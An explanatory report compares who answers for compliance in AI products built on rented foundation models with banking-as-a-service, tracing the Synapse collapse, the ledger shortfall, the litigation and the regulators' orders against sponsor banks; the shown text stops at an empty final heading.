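# Who answers for compliance when AI products are built on rented foundation models

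## What are the layers in a banking app and in an AI product?

Many companies build their artificial intelligence (AI) products on a foundation model that another company developed. A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a large AI model that can be adapted to many uses. The model provider develops the model and rents out access to it. A wrapper company builds a product on the rented model and sells it, often to a deployer, the organisation that uses the product. A deployer might be an employer with a hiring tool or a clinic with software that summarises doctors' visits. When such a product breaks a law or hurts someone, it is often unclear which of these organisations should have complied with the rules, which should have been watching, and which has to pay.

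Companies in finance have already faced a version of this problem. In banking-as-a-service, a company without a bank licence offers accounts, cards or payments through a licensed bank, called the sponsor bank (American writers often say "partner bank"). The arrangement became notorious in 2024, when the intermediary Synapse went bankrupt and thousands of people could not access their money. Comparing the two industries requires knowing roughly how each one works, so this section follows one deposit through a banking app and then one message through an AI product.

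### One deposit

Suppose a customer moves $100 into a savings app. The customer chose the app and will write to its support staff if something goes wrong. But the company behind the app cannot take deposits, which US law reserves for banks and a few similar institutions, so it passes the money to a sponsor bank.

*Banking, Technology, and Instability*, by the Cornell law professor Dan Awrey (2026), describes two ways for the bank to hold the customer's $100. The bank can open an account for the customer directly, which legally makes the customer a depositor of the bank. More often, the $100 goes into a pooled account, which is a single bank account in the app company's name that holds many customers' money. Bankers call this an FBO account, short for "for benefit of".

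When customers' money is pooled, the bank's own books may show one large balance and no names, so someone has to keep a separate ledger of each customer's share. The three federal bank regulators are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their *Request for Information on Bank-Fintech Arrangements Involving Banking Products and Services* (2024) says that the app company often plays a critical part in keeping these records. The bank and the record-keeper then have to reconcile their records, which means checking one party's against the other's and explaining every difference. If the ledger lists 10,000 customers with $4 million between them, the pooled account should contain $4 million.

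A middleware company often sits between the app company and the bank. Old banking systems are hard to connect to new apps, and before middleware, connecting them could mean sending batches of files back and forth. A middleware company builds the connection to a bank once and reuses much of the work for the next app. It may also keep the ledger, direct the flow of money and help the app company set up its compliance programme.

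Synapse, a middleware company, shows how complicated the chain can get. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, described its arrangements in an *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) against the company. At first Synapse worked with one bank, Evolve Bank & Trust, and gave new customers their deposit agreement on Evolve's behalf. In 2023 it began to offer a cash management programme. If a customer's app joined, the customer's money moved to pooled accounts that a Synapse subsidiary held in its own name at AMG National Trust Bank and several other banks. Evolve still sponsored the debit cards and received incoming transfers, while another bank, Lineage, sent outgoing ones. A customer's wages could arrive at Evolve, pass through the subsidiary to AMG, and leave as a rent payment through Lineage. Synapse was responsible for tracking each customer's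 money across all of them.

Customers saw a much simpler arrangement. Yotta, a savings app that used Synapse, put "FDIC INSURED" in capitals in its marketing and explained that Evolve held the deposits. This left out two limits that Awrey points out. Deposit insurance on a pooled account depends on accurate records of who owns what, and it pays out when the bank fails, not when the app company does.

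### One message

Now suppose a recruiter at a supermarket chain asks a hiring tool to rank forty applicants. The supermarket is the deployer and the recruiter is the user. The wrapper company's software adds the applications to the request, along with standing instructions on what the tool is for, how to lay out the answer, and what to refuse. The recruiter probably never sees these instructions. The software sends everything to a cloud platform, a company that rents out computing power, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service offers models from several providers. The model computes a ranking, which goes back through the wrapper company's software to the recruiter's screen.

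On this route, the model processes the message, but the company that made the model may not receive it. AWS explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it runs each provider's models in dedicated accounts inside its own network, and that the providers have no access to those accounts. If a wrapper company rents directly from the model provider instead, the provider handles the message itself.

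Several parties shape an AI product's answers, starting with the model provider, which trains the model and writes rules for it. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. Under what it calls the chain of command, its models should put OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates a small set of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults. For example, a user who asks for mockery can generally get it despite a default against abuse, but the model should not help a user with a bomb, whatever the developer has written.

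The developer here is the wrapper company. The supermarket, as the deployer, has no rank of its own in this order, so its wishes reach the model only if the wrapper company includes them in the instructions or the recruiter types them in.

Each layer can also try to stop a bad answer. The model provider can train the model to refuse, and the cloud platform can screen traffic. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS says it may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the model provider's, block a request when it detects apparent child sexual abuse images, and suspend customers who break the terms or ignore its enquiries. Under the same guide, the renting company is responsible for what it and its end users put in, and for the content that comes out. The wrapper company can add its own filter before the ranking appears, and the supermarket can require a person to check every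 rejection.

Who keeps the logs depends on the model, the settings and the date. On Bedrock, the wrapper company can switch on its own log of everything that goes in and out. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as of late November 2026, AWS also stores all prompts and replies for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days. Its staff may review them, because Anthropic, the model provider, requires human review as a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the content. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS stores nothing. For most of OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its automated classifiers flag, again for up to 30 days. Some customers can negotiate an exemption.

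The terms were different when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. The security firm Securosis complained in *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that customers could use the model on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. By late November, AWS did the reviewing itself and shared no content with model providers. Permission to read a recruiter's messages had moved from Anthropic to AWS within about six months, and a supermarket two layers away might not have heard about either arrangement.

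AI products can have more parts than this. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) outlines a hiring tool built on three components, which read scanned documents, extract the text and predict the candidate's quality. Its healthcare example involves at least four organisations: one develops a language model, and another adapts it by training it further on data from two unrelated hospitals.

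In their simplest form, the two structures line up like this:

| Role | Banking app | AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with the end customer | App company | Deployer, or the wrapper company if it sells to the public |
| Designs the product | App company | Wrapper company |
| Connects the product to the core | Middleware company | Cloud platform, if there is one |
| Supplies the rented core | Sponsor bank (licence, accounts, payments) | Model provider (foundation model) |
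| Holds what the customer hands over | Sponsor bank, often in a pooled account | Cloud platform or model provider, while the model runs |
| Keeps the detailed records | App company or middleware company | Wrapper company, cloud platform or model provider, depending on terms and settings |

### Renting the core

Banks have long bought their account software from specialists such as Fiserv and Jack Henry, rented storage from cloud platforms and relied on Visa and Mastercard for card technology. About two thirds of American community banks depend entirely on the software specialists for digital banking. But the bank kept the relationship with the customer. If the website went down, the customer called the bank, which had to sort out the problem with its supplier.

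Awrey argues that banking-as-a-service inverts this. The technology firm deals with customers and hires the bank to do the regulated work of taking deposits, issuing cards and making payments. The licensed bank becomes a supplier to an unlicensed company that it must also supervise. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC warned that a bank may struggle to oversee an app company that has more bargaining power, or whose revenue the bank has come to need. A bank that depends on that revenue would also hurt itself by ending the contract, its ultimate sanction.

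A wrapper company similarly deals directly with the customer and relies on a rented core, but it rents a capability rather than a licence.

Companies accept this dependence partly because a middleware company spares an app company the long process of connecting to a bank. Firms that are good at making apps also have an opening, because many small banks have been reluctant to spend heavily on modern software and many large ones are too cumbersome to change quickly. The sponsor bank gets fees and a cheap source of deposits.

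The remaining reason is the cost of regulation. By one estimate that Awrey cites, the biggest banks can spend over $1 billion a year on compliance. In a survey of banks with less than $100 million in assets, compliance averaged 8.7% of non-interest expenses. An app company that rents a bank can offer much the same products without most of that cost. Awrey calls this regulatory arbitrage, which means structuring a business to lower its regulatory costs without really changing what it does. He considers it as important as customer demand in driving the model, but concedes that the two are hard to separate.

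For AI, Hopkins and colleagues stress cost and specialisation. A business that rents a general-purpose model avoids the cost of training a powerful one itself and can concentrate on its own product. They see this division of labour as a sign of a healthy industry and do not cite avoiding regulation as a reason for it.

### Four ways to answer for a product

People who ask which company is "responsible" for a layered product may be asking any of four things.

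They may mean the company that owes a duty to a regulator, which can investigate and penalise it. Contracts between a bank and an app company commonly divide the work of checking identities, monitoring transactions and handling complaints, but the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC insist that "banks remain responsible for compliance with applicable law". The bank's duty is non-delegable, which means it stays with the bank even when a contract gives the work to someone else.

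They may mean the company that is liable, meaning a court can order it to pay the injured person damages. More than one company can be liable for the same loss. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can recover the whole amount from any one of them and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

Or they may mean the company that bears the cost under a contract, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. An indemnity moves money between companies after the event, but it does not change whom the regulator can pursue or whom the victim can sue.

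Last, they may mean the company that does the monitoring by reconciling the ledger, reading the logs and noticing when complaints pile up. That company may not owe anyone a duty to monitor, and the company that does may have no access to the logs.

Four different companies can hold these four positions at once. Suppose the supermarket's hiring tool marks down older applicants. The supermarket, as the employer, owes the duty under discrimination law, and the regulator opens a case against it. A rejected applicant sues the wrapper company, which designed the ranking, and wins damages. The model provider pays them because it had agreed to indemnify the wrapper company. Only the cloud platform stored and screened the messages, but it was looking for abuse of its service and had no reason to check anyone's age.

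## What happened when Synapse collapsed, and who bore the loss?

Synapse, the company that kept the records, ran out of money, and the banks that held the cash could not agree on whose it was. Savers bore the loss while the companies argued. As of May 2026, two years after the accounts froze, the US government had set aside about $46 million for the savers but had not paid any of it out.

### From the filing to the freeze

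On 22 April 2024, Synapse filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it restructures or sells itself under court supervision. It planned to sell its business to TabaPay, a payments company, but the sale fell through in May. About a month after the filing, Synapse shut down its services to several partners, including Evolve and Yotta, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Readies Lawsuit Over Synapse Customer Fund Record-Keeping* (2025).

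Evolve could no longer open the Synapse dashboard, where it used to see customers' statements, and it had no access to the underlying database. The bank still had cash but did not know whom to pay. Crowdfund Insider's *CFPB Allocates $46M to Victims of Synapse Fintech Collapse* recounts that customers of the affected apps could not use their debit cards, withdraw or transfer money, or receive their wages. Evolve alone later wrote to about 118,000 people.

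As it closed, Synapse gave each bank a final list, which it called a trial balance. The list named the customers whose money Synapse believed the bank was holding and gave each customer's balance as of 17 May. A week later the court replaced Synapse's management with a trustee, Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC. The judge, Martin Barash, told her to work with the banks to get the money back to its owners "as soon as humanly possible".

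McWilliams's *Chapter 11 Twelfth Status Report* (2024) explains that Synapse had no employees left and could not afford an independent reconciliation. McWilliams, the trustee, gave the banks Synapse's data, and each bank checked it in its own way and at its own pace. AMG started paying customers on the day she was appointed, and Lineage started in August. McWilliams's *Chapter 11 Trustee's Eleventh Status Report* (2024) shows that Evolve had paid out none of its pooled money by late October. Evolve began paying in November.

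### How a ledger and a pooled account drift apart

A small example shows how the records can go wrong. Ann, Ben and Cara each have $100 in a pooled account, so the bank's balance and the middleware company's ledger are both $300. Ann buys $40 of groceries. The ledger drops to $260 at once, but the card network doesn't collect the cash for two days, and until then the bank holds $40 more than the ledger lists. This gap is harmless, and a daily reconciliation would explain it.

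Next, the middleware company moves $150 to another bank that pays more interest. No customer asked for the transfer, so the customers' own transactions don't show whose $150 it was. The company might record it as all of Ben's money and half of Cara's. Everyone's total stays the same, but which bank owes which customer now depends on how the company chose to record the transfer.

Now suppose an error leaves the ledger $50 above the cash in the pool. The bank may have paid Cara $50 and nobody deducted it from the ledger, in which case the ledger is too high but nobody has lost anything. Or someone may have used $50 from the pool to cover a payment for another app's customers, in which case the ledger is right and the cash is gone. Finding out which happened means tracing individual transactions through the records of every bank involved. Meanwhile, the pool has enough cash for withdrawals to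 go through as usual until too many people want their money at once.

Synapse moved very large sums between banks. In a joint statement attached to McWilliams's November report, AMG and Lineage complained that Synapse often ordered bulk transfers unrelated to any customer's transactions, reportedly to earn more interest and to get more of the money under deposit insurance. By the two banks' count, they sent Evolve about $1.83 billion and received about $0.88 billion back. The trustee's early estimate of the gap, $85 million, is about 3% of the total transferred, so a fairly low error rate could have produced it.

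Evolve Bank & Trust's *Update on Ledger Reconciliation and Release of End User Funds* (2024) gives two examples of Synapse's ledger not matching the bank's cash movements. On 29 April 2024, the ledger showed customers of one app gaining about $85 million at Evolve in a day, but the bank had received only $2,686,233. The next day, it showed customers of another app losing more than $21 million, but Evolve had sent out only $814,132. Evolve treats these jumps as proof that the balances were wrong. They might instead be reassignments, since AMG and Lineage point out that Synapse had to change which customers it listed at which bank whenever it moved money in bulk. Even then, the ledger would be useless for deciding whom Evolve should pay, because it assigned the bank $85 million of customers' claims without the matching cash.

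About $6.5 million was held outside the pools, in accounts that belonged to individual customers, and McWilliams knew of no shortfall there. By November 2024 the banks had returned 91% of it, and Evolve blamed the delay in returning the rest on apps that did not answer its enquiries. These accounts were small, averaging about $135 for the 42,031 customers Evolve had paid, so the comparison with the pooled money is limited. Still, Synapse's records for these customers matched the cash, which suggests that pooling and bulk transfers caused much of the shortfall.

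### How much was missing

Wang (2024), writing for S&P Global in June 2024, reported the trustee's early figures. Synapse's ledger listed about $265 million owed to customers. The four banks, Evolve, Lineage, AMG and American Bank, held roughly $180 million, including reserves. The shortfall was about $85 million, or 32% of the amount owed according to the ledger.

Both numbers in this subtraction were uncertain, because the banks disputed the ledger and the cash figure changed as they worked through their accounts. McWilliams later estimated the shortfall at $65 million to $95 million, while the CFPB's case summary put it at $60 million to $90 million. McWilliams's own tables suggest a smaller gap, since they show $219 million in the pools on 24 May 2024. Mikula (2025) points out in *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout* that this is only $46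 million less than $265 million. McWilliams kept her higher range in the same reports.

By 12 November 2024 the banks had paid out, or were in the process of paying out, most of the pooled money they held:

| Bank | Pooled funds on 24 May 2024 | Paid or being paid by 12 November 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMG | $110.3 million | $109.9 million | 99.6% |
| Lineage | $61.8 million | $56.3 million | 91% |
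| Evolve | $46.9 million | $21.0 million | 45% |
| American Bank | $43,339 | $0 | 0% |
| Total | $219.1 million | $187.1 million | 85% |

The 85% is a share of what the banks held, which was less than customers were owed. Evolve had another $35.3 million in reserve funds, which it said it would distribute only if its reconciliation required it.

Customers did not share the shortfall equally. An equal split would have cost each of them about 32 cents on the dollar, based on the June figures. AMG paid in full the balances it had on its list for 12 apps, which together had more than 85,000 users. Evolve calculated its own figures and used a website to show each customer their total balance across all the banks and the part Evolve would pay. AMG and Lineage cite a Yotta customer with a total balance of $282,100 whose payment from Evolve was $579. How much customers lost depended heavily on where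 Synapse's transfers had left the cash, and they had no way of knowing where that was.

### Why deposit insurance did not pay

FDIC insurance compensates depositors when a bank fails. Synapse had failed, but it was not a bank and had no deposit insurance. No bank had failed, and Evolve stressed that its risk-based capital ratio, 15.11% at the end of March 2024, was above the threshold for the regulators' highest category.

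Wang reports that McWilliams also sought help from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a brokerage firm fails. Synapse had moved much of the money through a brokerage subsidiary, but the protection is for cash left with a broker to buy securities, and many of these customers had simply been saving. McWilliams noted that the CFPB mainly supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and all four banks were smaller.

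Barash objected to the companies calling these people "end users". He said they were depositors and that everyone should treat them that way. Many of them had thought so too. Awrey read 108 statements that victims sent to the court, and in at least 35 the victims explicitly mentioned expecting this kind of protection. Dozens of those who wrote had been using the apps for ordinary savings, such as money for a house or college.

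Even a bank failure might not have helped them, because the banks lacked the accurate records that insurance on a pooled account requires.

### Who blamed whom

Evolve blames Synapse, whose contract with the bank required it to keep a complete and accurate ledger and hand it over. In July 2024 Evolve hired the consulting firm Ankura to work out the true balances. Ankura copied more than 100 undocumented Synapse databases, about 10 terabytes, and went through more than 100 million transaction records. Evolve says this work confirmed that Synapse's ledgers contradicted Synapse's own transaction data, as well as records from the Federal Reserve and Evolve.

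Evolve also plays down its own role. In autumn 2023, about $650 million of customers' money moved from Evolve to AMG on Synapse's instructions, under the cash management programme. Evolve says this brought those customers' balances at Evolve to zero, and that it later held money for them only because it was still processing their payments.

Evolve may well be right that Synapse broke its contract, but Synapse's promise to keep good records was worth little once Synapse was bankrupt. Ankura's findings are also hard to assess from the outside, because Evolve paid for the work and refused to give McWilliams most of the details, citing pending litigation. She complained that customers knew more than she did about what Evolve would pay.

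AMG and Lineage argue that Evolve was investigating the wrong problem. They say nobody has shown that individual customers' balances were materially wrong, and the question is why those balances add up to more than the banks held. They note that many Yotta customers posted online that Evolve's figure for their total balance matched their own. If that was generally true, the ledger was roughly right about what people were owed, and the cash was missing. AMG adds that none of the 91,000 people it paid had reported a wrong amount. This is weaker evidence, since people who receive too much money have little reason to complain.

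The banks also blame each other for the lack of a joint reconciliation. Evolve says the other banks chose not to take part, so Ankura could not trace money beyond Evolve. AMG says it never received a request, and that it and Lineage had already done most of their own reconciliation work when Evolve announced its plan in August. Lineage had earlier told the trustee that, apart from one account, it only processed payments for Synapse, and that it had ended its main contract with Synapse for cause in March 2024.

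Sankaet Pathak, Synapse's co-founder and former chief executive, says the missing money is at Evolve. According to Mikula, Pathak claims that technical problems and the departure of Mercury, a banking app that left Synapse's platform, created a shortfall of about $92 million there. Evolve says Ankura's analysis proves him wrong. But the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, also cited a discrepancy of about $92 million at a bank that appears to be Evolve, in a case against two people connected to Synapse's brokerage subsidiary. This supports Pathak's account of the shortfall's size and location, but not his account of who caused it.

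Yotta sued Evolve in September 2024, accusing it of stealing or withholding more than $100 million of customers' money. Judge Trina Thompson dismissed the case in May 2025 because Yotta had not explained the alleged wrongdoing in enough detail, according to Banking Dive. Yotta tried again in June, this time alleging a Ponzi scheme. It claimed that Evolve had mixed more than $75 million of customer funds to cover a botched transfer for another company's customers, as Bloomberg Law's *Evolve Bank Dodges Yotta Suit Over Synapse-Linked Funds Misuse* (2026) reports.

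Thompson dismissed this version in February 2026 because Yotta had left out Synapse, which she considered a necessary party. She held that Yotta could refile in state court (Ruscoe, 2026, *Evolve Bank Freed From Fintech Yotta's Fraud Suit, For Now*). Yotta has since appealed and filed another suit that names Synapse as a defendant "out of an abundance of caution", although Banking Dive reports that Yotta does not intend to bring claims against Synapse.

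The February ruling shows that a middleware company's failure can block a lawsuit over another company's conduct. Yotta's complaint was about the bank, but its federal case could not proceed without Synapse, which no longer operated.

McWilliams did not name a culprit. She was "disappointed" in Evolve's results and urged the banks to share their data. She also took no position on whether a bank owes customers everything they deposited or only what is left in the pool. Thompson's dismissals did not settle that question, which determines whether the banks or the customers bear the shortfall.

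The bankruptcy ended without an answer either. Barash dismissed the case in November 2025 and allowed McWilliams to destroy the remaining records for privacy reasons, according to American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims*. The banks and Ankura already had copies of Synapse's data, so some evidence survived, but no neutral party was left to examine it. Crowdfund Insider also mentions a criminal probe.

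### Early warnings and clean audits

Signs of trouble appeared long before the bankruptcy. In November 2022, an Evolve manager and Synapse's controller exchanged emails about differences of hundreds of millions of dollars between Synapse's ledgers and what Evolve believed it held. In October 2023, credible allegations of a $13 million gap in customers' money became public.

Evolve's auditors nevertheless gave it clean opinions for every year from 2021 to 2024. Crowe audited the first three years and KPMG the last, by which time Synapse had collapsed and the shortfall was public. Mikula obtained the audit documents from the Federal Reserve through a freedom of information request.

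In February 2024, Crowe asked Synapse to confirm its end-of-2023 balances at Evolve. Synapse's general counsel objected that Evolve's list of accounts included 113 that were missing from the daily data Evolve sent to Synapse, and left out 29 that should have been there. The emails in the court file include no reply from Evolve to Synapse's requests to discuss this. Crowe signed its clean opinion on 29 March, 24 days before Synapse filed for bankruptcy.

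Auditors check whether a bank's own accounts fairly present its finances, so a bank can get a clean audit if its books match the total in a pooled account, even when the customer balances recorded by another company add up to a different amount. Todd Baker, a senior fellow at Columbia University, told Mikula that audits are not designed to catch this kind of risk, but he thought Evolve should have told its auditors about the reconciliation problems once it knew of them. Evolve did not answer Mikula's questions about whether it had withheld anything.

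### Who has paid

Apart from the banks' distributions, the main source of money is the CFPB. It sued Synapse in August 2025 for failing to keep adequate records and ensure they matched the banks'. Synapse settled without admitting or denying the allegations. On 12 September, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California issued its *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2025), which permanently bans Synapse from handling consumers' money and imposes a $1 penalty.

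The CFPB needed that $1 penalty to compensate Synapse's customers from its Civil Penalty Fund, which collects fines from companies that break consumer finance law. The fund can compensate victims only in cases where someone has received a penalty, but the money can come from fines in any case, so Synapse's customers can receive millions of dollars.

The judgment defines each customer's loss as:

*loss = balance in the app on 17 May 2024 − payments from the banks + interest*

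Someone who had $10,000 in the app and received $1,000 from the banks would have lost $9,000 plus interest, including interest for the delay in paying the $1,000. The formula starts from the customer's balance with the app, so nobody has to work out which bank had the money.

On 28 November 2025 the CFPB allocated $46,248,291 to Synapse's victims without explaining the figure. John McNamara, a former CFPB official, told American Banker in *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* that he had thought the amount might be as high as $90 million. The sum is close to the $46 million gap in McWilliams's tables, though Mikula says this may be a coincidence. It is also close to the fund's available balance at the end of September 2025, which the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026) gives as $47.3 million. The CFPB may have calculated the losses at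 $46 million, or the fund's balance may have limited the amount.

Regulators have also acted against other companies in the chain. They issued orders against Evolve and Lineage, including a June 2026 order against Lineage described in PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026). In May 2026 California's financial regulator fined Yotta $1 million for deceiving customers about the risk to their accounts, the app's first fine from any regulator, according to Banking Dive. Ren Lescault, who lost access to roughly $30,000 in Yotta and received $1 from the reconciliation, complained that the fine would not go to the people who lost money.

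California DFPI's *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026) told customers in May that the CFPB had not yet started taking claims. Mikula calculates that in past cases the first payment came an average of 682 days after the final judgment. At that pace, Synapse's customers would start receiving money in late July 2027, more than three years after their accounts froze.

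## Why did regulators hold the sponsor banks responsible, and what did that achieve?

Regulators held the sponsor banks responsible because US law puts the main duties on the bank and regulators' power over middleware companies is doubtful. They had issued orders against six sponsor banks before Synapse filed for bankruptcy. But those orders mostly dealt with money laundering, lending and the general oversight of partners, whereas people's savings were frozen because nobody could match a ledger to the cash. The FDIC proposed a rule about such ledgers in 2024 but has not adopted it.

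### Duties that stay with the bank

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires every bank to run a programme for spotting suspicious customers and payments. The programme must include internal controls, independent testing, an officer in charge, staff training and continuing checks on customers. According to *Who Owns the Compliance Failure?*, a guide to these cases by the law firm Shumaker, most app companies have no such duty of their own. Some count as money services businesses, which include firms that transmit money, but their duties are lighter than a bank's.

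If an app company promises its sponsor bank that it will watch for suspicious payments and then doesn't, it has broken its contract, and the bank may have broken the law as a result.

Regulators can also act when a bank behaves recklessly without breaking any specific rule. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets them order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" as well as a violation of law. Congress never defined that phrase. Some courts have relied on a description that John Horne, who then headed the agency supervising savings and loan associations, gave Congress in 1966. Horne described conduct that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and whose "possible consequences" include abnormal risk or loss. His description was broad enough to cover a bank that signed up app companies faster than it could supervise them, even if nobody had lost money yet.

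Most of these cases end in a consent order, a binding order that the bank accepts, usually without admitting or denying the charges.

In June 2023 the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC also issued joint guidance on third-party relationships. It covers almost any business arrangement between a bank and another company, and describes how the bank should plan the arrangement, check the partner, negotiate the contract and monitor the work. How much a bank should do depends on its size and the risks, but using a third party "does not diminish or remove" its responsibility to operate safely and obey the law.

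Awrey finds two weaknesses in this guidance. It does not have the force of law, so a regulator who wants to punish a bank still needs a statute or a binding rule. It also assumes that the bank deals with the customers and buys services from the other company. For example, it recommends contracts that require the third party to respond promptly to customers' complaints. This suits a bank that hires a call centre, but in banking-as-a-service the app company deals with the customers, and the bank may never hear the complaint. The regulators knew about these newer arrangements but said that the same longstanding principles apply to all of them, an answer Awrey calls "blunt and unhelpful".

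### The doubtful power over middleware

If the ledger was at Synapse, the obvious step was to send examiners there. The regulators' best legal basis for this is the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which Congress passed to let small banks jointly own technology companies so they could compete with large banks. Under one section, when a bank "causes to be performed for itself" a service that the Act authorises, its regulator can examine that work as if the bank had done it. Regulators have used this language to examine independent suppliers such as Jack Henry and AWS.

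Awrey doubts that the Act's examination power extends to banking-as-a-service, for three reasons. First, the Act authorises services by companies that banks own, so the power to examine may stop at those companies. If so, regulators cannot use it to examine AWS either. Second, the Act covers services a bank obtains "for itself", but a sponsor bank is performing services for someone else. Third, the list of services still dates from 1962 and includes sorting cheques, calculating interest and posting statements to customers.

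The second and third objections are weaker for keeping a ledger than for a middleware company's other work. The same list includes bookkeeping and accounting for a bank, and Evolve's contract required Synapse to keep an accurate ledger, so a regulator could reasonably argue that Synapse was doing bookkeeping for Evolve. But the regulator might well lose, because in 2024 the Supreme Court cut back the deference courts give to an agency's reading of a statute.

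The FDIC did have direct authority over what app companies told customers about deposit insurance, because federal law forbids false claims about it by anyone, including non-banks. In 2022 the crypto company Voyager Digital went bankrupt after falsely telling customers that FDIC insurance would protect them if Voyager itself failed. The FDIC tightened its rules in December 2023, and a non-bank company that mentions deposit insurance must now make clear that it is not a bank and that the insurance covers only a bank's failure. Its authority lets the FDIC object to an advertisement like Yotta's, but not to how a middleware company keeps its records.

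### The orders and when they came

The table below follows Shumaker's summary of the main orders, with Synapse's bankruptcy filing on 22 April 2024 as the dividing line.

| Bank | Regulator and date | Main faults | Before or after the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Ridge | OCC: agreement in August 2022, consent order in January 2024 | Breakdown of anti-money-laundering controls; failure to fix the problems from 2022 | Before |
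| Cross River | FDIC: March 2023 | Unsafe fair lending practices; weak oversight of partners' credit models | Before |
| Discover | FDIC: September 2023, amended in April 2025 | Inadequate system for complying with consumer protection rules | Before (amended after) |
| Lineage | FDIC: January 2024 | Weak checks on partners, anti-money-laundering compliance and oversight | Before |
| Piermont | FDIC: February 2024 | Controls and information systems too weak for its third-party business | Before |
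| Sutton | FDIC and Ohio: February 2024 | Unsafe or unsound practices; Bank Secrecy Act violations | Before |
| Thread | FDIC: May 2024 | Weak checks on partners, anti-money-laundering compliance and oversight | After |
| Evolve | Federal Reserve and Arkansas: June 2024 | Weak risk management of app partners, anti-money-laundering and consumer compliance | After |

Lineage and Thread have the same faults listed here because Shumaker describes their orders together. The joint entry also mentions "post-Synapse exposure" and fast growth through about 35 app programmes connected by Unit, another middleware company. The Synapse exposure cannot explain Lineage's order, because the FDIC issued it three months before Synapse filed for bankruptcy.

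Thread's order came within about six weeks of the filing. Bank examinations usually take much longer to produce an order, so the FDIC had probably found Thread's problems before Synapse failed.

The Federal Reserve said when it announced Evolve's order that it had acted independently of Synapse's bankruptcy, according to American Banker's *Fed hits Synapse partner Evolve Bank with cease-and-desist order*. Evolve traced the order to a routine review in 2023 and stressed that other banks had received similar ones. Its order is still the easiest to mistake for a response to the collapse, because Evolve was at the centre of it. Shumaker lists the bank's failure to reconcile pooled accounts for Synapse's customers among the faults.

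The Federal Reserve ruled out Synapse's bankruptcy as the reason for the order. But Synapse was one of Evolve's main partners in 2023, so a review of how the bank managed its partners may well have included that relationship.

### What the banks had to do

The orders required a lot of work, some of it surprisingly basic. Sutton had to make a full inventory of its third-party relationships, which suggests that it hadn't been supervising its partners closely. It also had to set up a compliance committee on its board and name a manager for each partnership, whose job included monitoring and reports of suspicious activity.

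Regulators made Piermont review all its transactions since September 2022, about 17 months' worth, for signs that it had missed something, and review how it had handled customers' disputes over electronic payments since August 2020. Cross River, whose partners used their own models to decide who got credit, had to pay for an independent assessment of whether it could monitor them. It also had to assess the risks of every credit product and third party.

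The Federal Reserve took more direct control of Evolve, requiring the bank to get written approval before its fintech division could take on a new partner or drop an existing one. Dropping a partner can harm customers, because an app company that loses its bank overnight may leave them without working cards or access to their money. Evolve also had to write procedures for identifying the risks of each partner and product, and create a programme for handling customer complaints.

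Regulators' orders required Lineage and Thread to prepare for a partner's failure, with plans for ending a significant partnership in an orderly way and for handling interruptions at third, fourth and fifth parties. A third party is a company the bank deals with directly, a fourth party is that company's own supplier or partner, and so on down the chain. If a bank's contract is with a middleware company, the company behind the app that customers use may be a fourth party whose managers the bank has never met.

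Shumaker concludes that regulators now treat the lack of such a plan as a violation in itself. That is more than its own table shows, since the plans appear only in the joint entry for Lineage and Thread, but it is still good advice for a bank's lawyers.

The order was meant to change how Evolve operated. None of the requirements that American Banker lists was about repaying Synapse's customers, so app customers with frozen savings got nothing directly from the order.

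### Did supervision come in time?

Regulators found weak banks, but not in time to protect Synapse's customers. Evolve's staff were discussing differences of hundreds of millions of dollars with Synapse in November 2022. The Federal Reserve conducted its review in 2023 and issued its order in June 2024, about a month after the accounts froze.

Lineage is a harder case because the FDIC issued its order in January 2024, three months before Synapse's bankruptcy. Lineage ended its main contract with Synapse in March but still held $61.8 million of customers' money in late May. Three months left little time to untangle the relationship, especially since Synapse kept the records of who owned the money.

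In these orders, regulators were also mostly looking for criminals moving money and for unfair lending, which are both real risks when a small bank takes on many app companies. Shumaker doesn't list a failure to reconcile a pooled account among the faults of the six earlier banks, although Piermont's weak information systems come close. A bank can screen every customer properly and still not know how much of the pool belongs to each of them.

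Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman and now its chairman, argued in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) that the Synapse problems could have come to light much sooner if all the partner banks had kept better records and reconciled them often. His criticism of the banks also applies to their examiners, who could have asked to see the reconciliations.

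The orders pushed some banks out of the business or slowed them down. Blue Ridge is the clearest example. The OCC lifted its order only after the bank had overhauled its controls and left banking-as-a-service. That solved the problem at Blue Ridge, but its app partners had to find another sponsor if they wanted to continue, so some of the risk may have moved to other banks. Hill estimates that only a few dozen banks were heavily involved in this kind of business in 2024, so eight banks under orders is a large share.

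Lineage received another order on 24 June 2026, but it mostly addresses the ordinary problems of a small bank with weak earnings and bad loans. PYMNTS reports that the bank has to produce a three-year business plan and a profit plan, maintain a capital plan, manage its interest rate risk, and reduce both its problem loans and its traditional brokered deposits, which are deposits obtained through an intermediary. The bank changed its name to Harpeth Bank and Trust in September.

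### The unfinished rule on ledgers

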